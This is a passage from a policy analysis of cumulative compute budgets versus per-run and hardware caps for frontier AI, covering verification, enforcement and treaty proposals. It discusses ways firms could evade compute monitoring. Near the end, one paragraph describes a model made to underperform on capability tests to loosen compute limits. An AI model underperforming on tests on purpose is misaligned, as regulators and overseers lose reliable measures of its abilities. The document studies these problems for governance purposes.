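| Allowances per FLOP rise with the size of the run | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 26.7 |

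A holding limit looks simplest and has the largest effect here, but it also restricts firms that want allowances for harmless purposes, such as serving many users. The hypothetical firm's chips would use up 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three months. Firms could avoid the limit by taking turns training one model, each using its own allowances, or by setting up subsidiaries. The regulator would have to add up the allowances used to train each model as well as those held in each account.

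A two-for-one trading ratio cuts the largest run almost in half, but this lowers the score by only 0.3 because the score is logarithmic. To match the holding limit, the regulator would have to require 9.5 bought allowances for each FLOP, which would also end most ordinary trade.

Trading ratios may be more useful between countries. *On National and International Trade in Greenhouse Gas Emission Permits (2002)* examines what a country could do when its firms buy foreign permits. It could charge a tariff, limit imports or count each foreign permit as less than a domestic one. All three restrict trade, although an international market would benefit both countries in the paper's model. With compute, a country might refuse to sell to a military rival at any price.

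Weights that rise with the size of a run seem the most promising of these rules, because they leave small runs alone. The example in the table requires one allowance per FLOP for runs up to 10²⁶ FLOP. A run twice that size needs two allowances per FLOP, and so on. For a run of *C* FLOP, above the threshold, the number of allowances needed is

C × (C/10²⁶) = C²/10²⁶.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore need 10²⁸ allowances. A regulator could combine these weights with Christoph's risk multipliers, which depend on a developer's safeguards.

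The weights would have to apply to a model's total training, or a developer could divide one run into twenty stages and receive the lowest weight for each. The threshold would also have to fall as software improved.

### When would a tax work better?

A government could tax each FLOP instead of limiting the total. Bornstein and Bedi mention this option but prefer a cap with trading. A tax fixes the price of computation and lets the quantity vary, while a cap does the reverse. The choice matters when the government doesn't know how much firms will want to compute.

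The economist Martin Weitzman set out the standard rule for choosing between a tax and a cap in 1974. A tax works better if the harm from each extra unit stays fairly constant while the cost of cutting back rises steeply, and a cap works better if the harm rises steeply. Suppose every 10²⁶ FLOP causes $100 million of harm, however much firms compute. A tax of $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP makes firms stop when another run is no longer worth the harm, even if the government has badly misjudged demand. A cap based on the same misjudgement would block worthwhile runs or permit runs that aren't worth the harm.

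Now suppose computation does almost no harm up to a total of 10²⁷ FLOP and could be catastrophic beyond it. A cap just below that total prevents the catastrophe, but a tax might not, because firms might want to compute more than the government expected.

Hasegawa and Salant cite a carbon dioxide simulation in which firms couldn't save permits and the best tax produced about five times the benefit of the best cap. In later simulations with saving, a cap did about as well as a tax for the first 10 to 20 years. Hasegawa and Salant also report that a cap becomes more attractive if pollution decays slowly or if the benefits of cutting it grow quickly over time. Both conditions could apply to compute when the danger comes from models and methods that last.

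A tax seems better suited to gradual harms from serving users, such as spam or heavy electricity use, while a cap seems better suited to training that might produce a dangerous capability. For much the same reason, Calero combines a tax and a cap for research compute.

A government that chose a tax would still need to estimate *g*. If a firm pays $100 million in tax on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today and efficiency triples every year, it would pay about $1.2 million on an equivalent run in four years. The government would have to triple the tax rate every year to keep the same charge on effective compute.

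A mixed scheme would cap compute but sell extra allowances at a high fixed price. If the government sold as many as firms wanted, the price could never rise above that level, but the total would no longer be fixed. To keep to a cumulative budget, the government would have to set the extra allowances aside from the original total and stop selling when they ran out.

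## Could a compute account be verified and enforced?

Inspectors could probably keep a rough compute account for large, known data centres today, mostly from records the operators already have. They couldn't yet keep an accurate one for a firm or state determined to cheat, because tamper-resistant counters for AI chips exist only as designs and small clusters are hard to find. Penalties are also a problem because a fine can't undo a training run.

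### What an inspector would need to know

An installed-stock cap requires the least information. An inspector has to count the chips or add up their speeds, and an accurate count the next year corrects any mistake in this year's.

To enforce a per-run cap, an inspector must know which computation went into which model. A first step is to tell training apart from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research showing that such software becomes less accurate when operators disguise their work. Even after identifying training, the inspector would still have to link each piece of it to a particular model.

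A cumulative budget for all computation makes this sorting unnecessary, because every FLOP counts against the same allowance, whatever it is for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead sketches a log that adds up the FLOP behind one workload across many chips. A firm could make the workload look smaller by bringing in results from an earlier computation as if they were ordinary data, so auditors would also have to check where the data came from. Under a budget for all computation, the earlier work would already have counted against the firm's allowance, as long as it ran on metered chips.

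However, a cumulative account needs a complete history, starting with an opening balance. If a firm's allowance depends on its past use, or on models it trained before the scheme began, inspectors have to reconstruct its compute use from years when nobody metered it. From then on, the record must have no gaps. If the hypothetical firm's meters failed for 30 days, its 100,000 chips could have performed up to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time at full rated speed, about 5% of its lifetime budget, and inspectors might not be able to establish the true figure later.

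The regulator could charge the firm this maximum for any gap, which would give the firm a reason to keep the meters running. For this to work, tampering would have to leave a trace, but it wouldn't have to be impossible. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI hardware in general, following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

### Where are the chips?

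Methods for enforcing export controls could also help with a compute budget. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that the US Commerce Department set up a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the chips there with the registry. Visits are effective but expensive, and inspectors can be deceived. A 2026 US indictment alleges that smugglers set out non-working copies of servers that they had already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

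They also suggest a cheaper check, in which the regulator picks chips at random and gives the owner a day or two to send them to a nearby US embassy. If 1% of the hypothetical firm's chips have secretly gone elsewhere and the regulator asks for 300, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This wouldn't disrupt the firm much, because it would replace about 450 chips a year anyway at the rate Avellar and Grunewald cite from an American supercomputing centre.

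Chips can also show roughly where they are. A server at a known location sends a message that only a chip with the right secret key can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that a determined operator could evade it.

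A trustworthy registry would be enough for an installed-stock cap. For a compute budget, inspectors also need to know how much the chips compute.

### Measuring the computation

The most direct method would be to count operations on the chips. The H100 already has counters that can do this, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Ansari also describes a design by Petrie that would put thousands of small security circuits on each chip. The circuits would hold a "usage allowance" that shrinks with each authorised computation, so the chip could enforce a compute budget by itself.

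The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The hypothetical firm would have used up its lifetime budget by then.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports even wider disagreement about hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic experts expect developing it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

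Data centres already meter their electricity. If the hypothetical firm's chips draw one kilowatt each, running them day and night uses about 880 gigawatt-hours a year. Records showing half as much would suggest that many of the chips had been idle. But Kimpson and colleagues found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could have taken place.

More detailed electrical measurements can help check whether a chip is doing its declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a laboratory test that recorded the current flowing to an AI chip. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips monitored separately would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also needs an accurate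 recording of the declared work for comparison.

Other researchers want to check the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo says it is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips. The system would record network traffic and repeat declared computations to check them. Amodo also says that a startup, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. Amodo gives no results for either project.

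| Method | What it shows | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip-hours for each customer | In use |
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are on site | In use for export controls |
| Electricity meters | Rough level of activity | In use |
| Timed replies from chips | Approximate location | Prototype, with a product in development |
| Sensors for a chip's supply current | Whether activity matches the declared work | Laboratory prototype |
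| Repeating declared computations | Whether the declared work really ran | Pilot under construction |
| Central chip registry | Which chips exist and who owns them | Proposal |
| Fingerprints of all network traffic | Evidence for checking declared work | Design |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | FLOP performed by each chip | Design |

### Do the figures add up?

Even without reliable counters, an inspector can check a firm's declared total by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, running time and utilisation. For the hypothetical firm's 100,000 chips, running all year at 40% utilisation, this gives about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

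Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to establish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and how engineers set it up. The table assumes that the inspector can narrow it down to within ten percentage points of 40%.

| Utilisation | Compute in a year | How long 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would last |
|---|---|---|
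| 30% | 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.3 years |
| 40% | 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.0 years |
| 50% | 1.58 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years |

An error of ten percentage points in utilisation changes the firm's total by a quarter, or about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Miscounting the chips by 1,000 would change it by only 1%. If the firm understated its utilisation by ten points every year, over four years it could hide a normal year's computation. Random errors would partly cancel and add up to about half as much, but a firm that wanted to cheat would err in the same direction every year.

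Honest firms can also declare too little if they don't count the operations that chips often repeat during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A budget should count the larger number. A regulator could stop firms from blaming every discrepancy on repetition by limiting how many operations the chips may perform for each one the model requires, an option that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes.

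Erben and colleagues discuss how the EU could verify the training compute that developers declare. One option is to compare an estimate based on the hardware with another based on the size of the model and its training data. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they suggest treating a discrepancy as evidence of a breach only if it is implausibly large, such as a factor of more than ten. This is far too coarse for a budget, since a firm could hide half its computation within a twofold discrepancy. The comparison also can't reliably detect fraud, because the developer supplies the figures for both estimates.

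Cloud companies could use their billing records to provide figures that are more independent of the developer. This works less well if the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or the same company. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad.

A regulator could avoid estimating utilisation by counting every hour a chip is active as if it ran at full rated speed. The hypothetical firm would then need allowances for 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and the regulator could make the budget 2.5 times as large to compensate. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would give the firm 25% more computation for the same allowances, but it could never perform more FLOP than its allowances covered. The inspector would need to know only which chips the firm had, their rated speeds and when they were active.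 This seems the most practical kind of compute account until better counters exist.

### Computation outside the account

Checking the computation a firm declares doesn't reveal what it left out. Erben and colleagues suggest that governments require cloud companies to identify large customers, and that regulators keep a map of big clusters, to help find undeclared training runs. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, exactly the combined rated speed of the hypothetical firm's chips.

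Regulators could also investigate models that perform better than their declared compute would suggest, although the cause might be better software rather than hidden computation. Employees could report violations, and Erben and colleagues note that EU law already protects whistleblowers.

*How to Catch a GPU*, from July 2026, divides verification into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing unmonitored chips. According to the paper, the first two should remain manageable even if small clusters become powerful enough to matter, because inspectors could shut down a monitored site as a last resort and only a few companies can make advanced chips.

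Finding hidden chips is much harder. Satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but may miss smaller ones. If a state actively hid its chips, the paper couldn't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, a tenth of what the hypothetical firm uses.

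The paper estimates that roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. This is 5% of the total, but hidden chips matter more as the budget gets tighter. If a budget cut the computation done by all the other chips from 95 units to 10, and the hidden chips continued to do 5, the hidden chips would account for a third of the world's computation.

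Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty. Avellar and Grunewald report that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency now uses a broader range of information about each country.

Countries that don't join the scheme could keep computing openly. In climate policy, "leakage" means that emissions move to places with weaker limits. Compute could leak more easily than factory emissions, because a firm can rent foreign chips without moving a factory. Members could limit the chips they export to non-member countries and forbid their own firms from renting chips in those countries.

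*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Barnett thinks governments might be able to manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, but not if those states had enough untracked hardware.

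Knowledge can also spread without leaving any record in a compute account. For example, a researcher who moves abroad takes useful methods along. Monitoring AI systems for signs of restricted research might catch some of the resulting work, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that such monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

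Barnett's August 2026 paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It classes a failure of hardware monitoring as reversible and the wide spread of chips as difficult to reverse. It classes better algorithms and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A regulator could therefore repair a broken metering system but be unable to undo what happened while it was broken.

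### What penalty fits an overrun?

A firm in the EU's carbon market that surrenders too few permits pays a fine of €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013. It must still surrender the missing permits the following year, which preserves the cap. If it is 1,000 tonnes short and permits cost €70, it pays €100,000 in fines, before the inflation adjustment, and €70,000 for permits. Member states enforce this under their own laws, and a firm can't opt out while it runs a factory that the scheme covers.

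The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty from 1997, limited countries' emissions but had no fines. A country that exceeded its limit for the first period, 2008–2012, was supposed to lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. But countries had to agree on their next limits, and any of them could leave with a year's notice. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but accepted no limit for the second period, so they had no future allowance to deduct a penalty from.

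Under Kyoto's rule, a firm that exceeded its compute budget by 10²⁶ FLOP would lose 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP from a later allowance. If the deduction came four years later and efficiency tripled every year, the firm would give up about 105 times as much effective compute as it gained. That penalty looks severe, but the firm would have had four years to use the model it trained with the extra compute, and a firm at the end of its lifetime budget would have no later allowance to lose.

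A fine must also account for the chance that the regulator misses the overrun. If an overrun is worth $1 billion to a firm and the regulator detects one overrun in four, the fine must exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable. For a model that gives its owner a decisive lead, or that could cause a catastrophe, the necessary fine may be more than any firm could pay.

The regulator could order the firm to delete the model, but Barnett describes verifying deletion as an unsolved problem. Training usually creates many copies, and even the largest open model takes up only about a terabyte. Monitoring the firm's chips to make sure nobody runs the model would be more realistic, though it wouldn't help if someone had already taken a copy elsewhere.

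Preventing overruns therefore deserves more effort than punishing them. Besides requiring allowances before a large run begins, the regulator could hold back a quarter of each firm's budget, about the size of the measurement error in the example, and release it once audits had confirmed the firm's past use. Small overruns could then come out of this reserve. For a deliberate overrun, the regulator could make the firm switch off its chips. At Kyoto's ratio, the hypothetical firm would have to keep all its chips off for about 38 days after an overrun of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors can verify that a chip has no power much more easily than they can verify what it computes.

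No regulator has this kind of authority over a powerful state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt another country's AI development. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force in extreme cases, but expects that leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own AI development would follow through on enforcement. Canada's withdrawal is a reason to doubt this, although a government might take an immediate threat from AI more seriously than gradual warming.

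A state that left a compute treaty would keep its chips, its models and everything its researchers had learned. The treaty could require it to keep its meters running during a notice period and allow the other members to suspend their own limits immediately. These terms would make leaving less attractive, but if a major state left anyway, the world's compute budget would probably collapse.

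## Does a cumulative budget limit capability better than a cap on runs or hardware?

A cumulative budget usually limits the most capable model less than a per-run cap does, until the budget has almost run out. Better software weakens both limits at the same rate. Only a budget limits total computation, but a patient firm can avoid most of the budget's effect by using its allowance late. A budget is therefore more useful alongside a cap on runs or hardware than in place of one.

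### Caps in the treaty proposals

Several treaty proposals set numerical limits for a simpler alternative, a cap on individual training runs. The treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil in 2023 would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate it above 10²¹. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals like this one and finds that their thresholds are generally lower than the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP used in legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a ceiling, which *How to Catch a GPU* lists as 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and others, would permit runs a thousand times as large as his treaty would.

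The table combines the figures in *How to Catch a GPU* with those of the 2023 treaty.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| MIRI's agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
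| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

All the training limits apply to one model at a time. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in *Keep the Future Human* covers running a model rather than training it. That limit equals the combined rated speed of the hypothetical firm's 100,000 chips.

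The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has explained its FLOP thresholds in the most detail. Its example agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting capability directly would be ideal, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. They can, however, estimate the FLOP for a run before it starts.

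Nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would take. Scaling laws can't provide the number, because they predict a model's loss rather than its abilities and assume that methods and data stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore chose a limit slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI acknowledges that even this limit is risky, since 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence with existing methods.

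The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them free to download. Governments couldn't stop people from using these, but they might stop anyone from making large improvements to them.

The hardware limit helps enforce the training limits. According to MIRI's agreement, 16 H100s at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored group with that hardware could easily pass the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the higher one.

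Better software would soon change that. If efficiency tripled every year, after four years the same 16 chips could match today's two-year run in nine days. If it grew sixfold every year, they would need about 14 hours. This is why MIRI would also ban some research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

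MIRI's agreement gives two more reasons for the ban. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The agreement cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. The second is that researchers might find an approach that needs far less compute than today's. A cumulative budget would be just as vulnerable to both.

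### What each cap limits

A per-run cap limits only the size of each new model, however many models, experiments and users the firm has.

An installed-stock cap limits how fast a firm can compute, and so how many copies of an AI system it can run at once. At Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per query, the hypothetical firm's chips could answer about 50,000 queries a second. If each AI agent did that much computation every ten seconds, the firm could run 500,000 agents. More efficient models would let the same chips run more agents.

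A cumulative budget limits how much compute a firm uses in total but not how fast it uses it. A firm with ten times as many chips could run five million of these agents, although it would use up the lifetime budget of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in less than five months. That might be long enough for a large cyberattack or a great deal of automated research.

### Comparing the caps over four years

No published source seems to compare these limits directly, so this section compares them using illustrative arithmetic for the hypothetical firm. The starting assumption is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, whatever the firm does.

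After four years, a run at a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP provides 81 times as much effective compute as at the start, or 8.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Ho and colleagues also checked this kind of progress directly by looking for later models that used the same training compute as earlier leading models but did better. The median improvement was about 0.4 points a year on their capability scale, slightly above their main estimate of 0.3.

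A budget behaves differently because the firm uses it up. Suppose the firm uses its budget *B* evenly over four years. After *t* years it has B(1 − t/4) left. If it then put everything it had left into one run, using the best methods of that date, the effective compute of the run would be

E = 3ᵗ × B(1 − t/4).

Waiting improves the methods but leaves less of the budget. Methods improve at a proportional rate of ln 3 a year, while the remaining budget shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/(4 − t). The largest possible run peaks when the two rates are equal:

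4 − t = 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91, so t ≈ 3.1.

By then 23% of the budget is left, and each FLOP does as much as 30 did at the start. The largest possible run is therefore equivalent to about 6.8B, or 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at the start. This figure then falls, reaching zero at the end of the fourth year.

With sixfold annual growth, the peak comes when 4 − t = 1/ln 6 ≈ 0.56, at about 3.4 years. Only 14% of the budget remains by then, but each FLOP is worth 477 FLOPs at the start, so the largest run is worth about 67B. Raising annual growth from threefold to sixfold makes the peak almost ten times as high.

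The table again uses threefold growth and shows the effective compute of the largest run a firm could start at each date, in units of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Run starts after | Per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 chips used for one year | Budget used evenly, remainder in one run | Whole budget saved, then used in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.1 | 1.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 3.8 | 11 | 15 |
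| 2 years | 0.9 | 11 | 23 | 45 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 34 | 34 | 135 |
| 4 years | 8.1 | 102 | 0 | 405 |

Some of the budgets would need more chips to be practical. With 100,000 chips, a single run that used the whole budget would take four years, and its methods would be badly out of date by the end.

For nearly the whole period, the per-run cap limits a single run more tightly than the budget does. A budget is the tighter limit only when the amount remaining is smaller than the cap. With even use, the remaining budget drops below 10²⁶ FLOP only in the last 29 days. Efficiency doesn't change this comparison, because it multiplies both limits equally.

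Once the budget is spent, the firm under it can't train anything, while the firm with a per-run cap can still train better models every year. The capped firm's largest permitted run overtakes the peak reached under the budget about 5.3 years after the start, or about 4.5 years with sixfold growth.

These results depend on the chosen levels. If the per-run cap were as large as the whole budget, it would permit a run equivalent to 81B after four years, 12 times the budget's peak. But a single budget for everything a firm does would have to be much larger than one run, so it would normally limit the best model less tightly than a per-run cap.

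The installed-stock cap and the budget have the same effect on this firm at first, because it runs all its chips either way. The budget limits the firm only once the allowance runs out. After ten years, the firm would have used about 750 times as much effective compute under the cap as under the budget. This is the strongest result in favour of a budget, but it assumes that the firm uses its allowance steadily from the beginning.

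### Saving the budget for a burst

A firm that saved its whole budget for four years could use it in a run worth 81*B*, which is 12 times the peak under even use. With sixfold growth, the run would be worth 1,296*B*. The firm's original chips can do only about a quarter of *B* in a year, so it would need four times as many to finish the run in one year and 16 times as many to finish it in three months.

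If the firm waits longer, it doesn't need extra chips. Suppose it does no computing for six years, then runs its 100,000 chips for four years until the budget is gone. Compared with running them for all ten years with no budget, it uses 60% fewer FLOP but gets about 99% of the effective compute, since nearly all the effective compute comes from the last few years.

Few companies could do this, because they need revenue and their competitors would take their customers. A government that wanted a powerful AI for military use in ten years might be more patient, and it wouldn't have to buy the chips until the sixth year.

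A similar burst could follow the end of an international agreement. The AI Futures Project warns that an agreement to slow AI would leave a lot of compute that nobody was using to improve capabilities, and that this compute could produce very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its proposed remedy, in the *AI 2040* scenario, is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the parties would also lose their chips in a collapse.

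All three limits can leave chips available for a burst of training. Under a per-run cap, the chips are used to serve users, and a government that abandoned the cap could switch them to training. Once a firm exhausts its cumulative budget, its chips sit idle unless it sells or rents them to someone with allowances.

### Combining a budget with another cap

A hardware cap limits how quickly a firm can use saved compute. If the hypothetical firm saved its budget for four years but could never have more than 100,000 chips, a one-year run would be worth about 20B instead of 81B. On the logarithmic scale, where a tenfold increase adds one point, this lowers the best model's score from 29.6 to 29.0. The hardware cap would have this effect even without the budget. The budget would add only a limit of four years on the chips' total running time, which the firm could use whenever it chose.

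MIRI's agreement would also let its executive council limit the number of AI chips that factories make each year, so that no country could build up a large stock, leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. Inspectors could also restrict how fast chips run, to make it easier to distinguish serving users from training.

Expiry works better against saving, if the regulator sets the right rate. With threefold growth a year and a matching expiry rate of two-thirds a year, the firm can never use its budget to train a better model than it could have trained on the first day.

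If efficiency really grows sixfold a year, an unused budget is worth 16B after four years, still far below the 1,296B it would be worth without expiry. But steady use and expiry together exhaust the firm's budget in about a year and a half, so this combination is more like a temporary permit than a lifetime allowance.

A per-run cap is the most effective addition to a cumulative budget for limiting a firm's best model. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a firm that saved its budget for four years could train a model worth 8.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, one-fiftieth of what it could train without the cap. The budget would then limit the firm to 50 runs at the cap, or fewer if it also ran experiments and served users. Together, the two limits would hold back the firm's research as well as its largest model.

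If efficiency triples annually, the regulator would still have to lower the per-run cap from 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years and 1.5 × 10²² after eight to keep effective compute constant. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 1.5 × 10²² FLOP in about 11 days. A falling cap therefore helps only until the forbidden runs become too small for inspectors to find. A budget has the same weakness, because the operator of a hidden cluster doesn't report its use under either scheme.

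### Adjusting the limits to measured capability

A regulator could measure efficiency gains instead of guessing their rate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. Suppose the most efficient model to reach a certain score last year used 10²⁶ FLOP, and another developer has now reached it with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would divide the per-run cap by five.

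Applying the same correction to a budget would affect firms unequally. If the regulator divided every unused allowance by five, a firm that had saved its whole budget would lose 80% of it, while a firm that had already used 80% would lose only 16% of its original budget. This may be fair, since the saver would otherwise gain most from the new methods, but a firm could protect itself by computing sooner. The regulator also can't reduce the effective compute of runs that have already finished.

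Tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's wording can greatly affect the result, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. They cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

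Al Ramiah and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using broad performance tests to adjust the compute limit, rather than testing each model to decide whether it is safe. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This seems sensible, because a regulator needs only a rough estimate of how much efficiency has improved to correct a cap, but would need a very good test to declare a particular model harmless.

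A developer could also defeat the correction by making its model perform badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project, which would use capability scores to adjust how companies divide their compute, thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared. The auditors would need access to models that companies use only internally.

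The frequency of revisions matters too. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have countries review the thresholds at least once a year. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. If efficiency triples annually, a cap becomes three times as loose in a year but only 20% looser in two months. If efficiency grows sixfold annually, the cap becomes 35% looser in two months.

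Governments might be unable to agree that often. MIRI's agreement would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto it. A country that benefited from a loose limit could therefore block a correction.

Limits may also need to rise. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the caps to offset better algorithms, or raise them if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. MIRI suggests waiting until a research field has had years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says it is still unclear under what conditions limits should be relaxed.

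A lifetime budget works poorly if it is revised often, because firms can't plan around the total. They may use their allowances early if they expect a cut, or save them if they expect safety research to let them do more with each one.

### When the budget runs out

A firm that has used up its budget still has its existing models, but it can keep serving users with them only if inference does not count toward the budget.

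If inference counts toward the budget, the firm has to save some compute to serve its customers. Suppose it sets aside a tenth of its lifetime budget, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With as much traffic as Bornstein and Bedi estimate for OpenAI, the firm would use up this reserve in 250 days. It would then have to shut down a service that millions of people might depend on. The government would come under great pressure to grant more allowances, and firms might plan on that.

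If inference is exempt from the budget, the firm can keep all its chips running for as long as they last. It can also get more from its old models without training new ones. Ansari's examples include letting a model reason for longer, or generating several answers and choosing the best. A separate annual allowance for inference would avoid both an abrupt shutdown and unlimited use, though auditors would have to distinguish serving users from research.

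Neither rule is good at containing a dangerous model once it has been trained. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Eight of the hypothetical firm's chips use about 10²³ FLOP in a year, or 0.002% of its lifetime budget. A budget can limit how many copies of the model a firm runs over time, but almost any leftover allowance is enough to run one.

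This is a particular problem if the model can do AI research. Barnett argues that such a model could rapidly improve algorithms through inference alone. Suppose the firm uses the last of its research budget to train the model, and inference is exempt. The firm can't train a successor, but the model can keep looking for methods that would let another firm train one with fewer FLOP.

A budget for all computation can also stop AI activities in the wrong order. MIRI's agreement would ban the largest training runs from the start and let people continue using existing models. Under a lifetime budget, a firm could train its most dangerous model early, then be unable to serve even its safest one once the budget ran out. A government worried mainly about new capabilities would prefer MIRI's order, but one worried about electricity use or the number of jobs AI takes over might reasonably want a limit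 on all computation.

### Are simpler caps enough?

The main argument for a per-run cap is that it applies to the decision that creates the danger. A regulator can refuse permission for a run that is too large, whatever the developer did before. A firm that stays below the cap can serve as many customers as it likes, so harmless uses don't compete with research for a single compute allowance.

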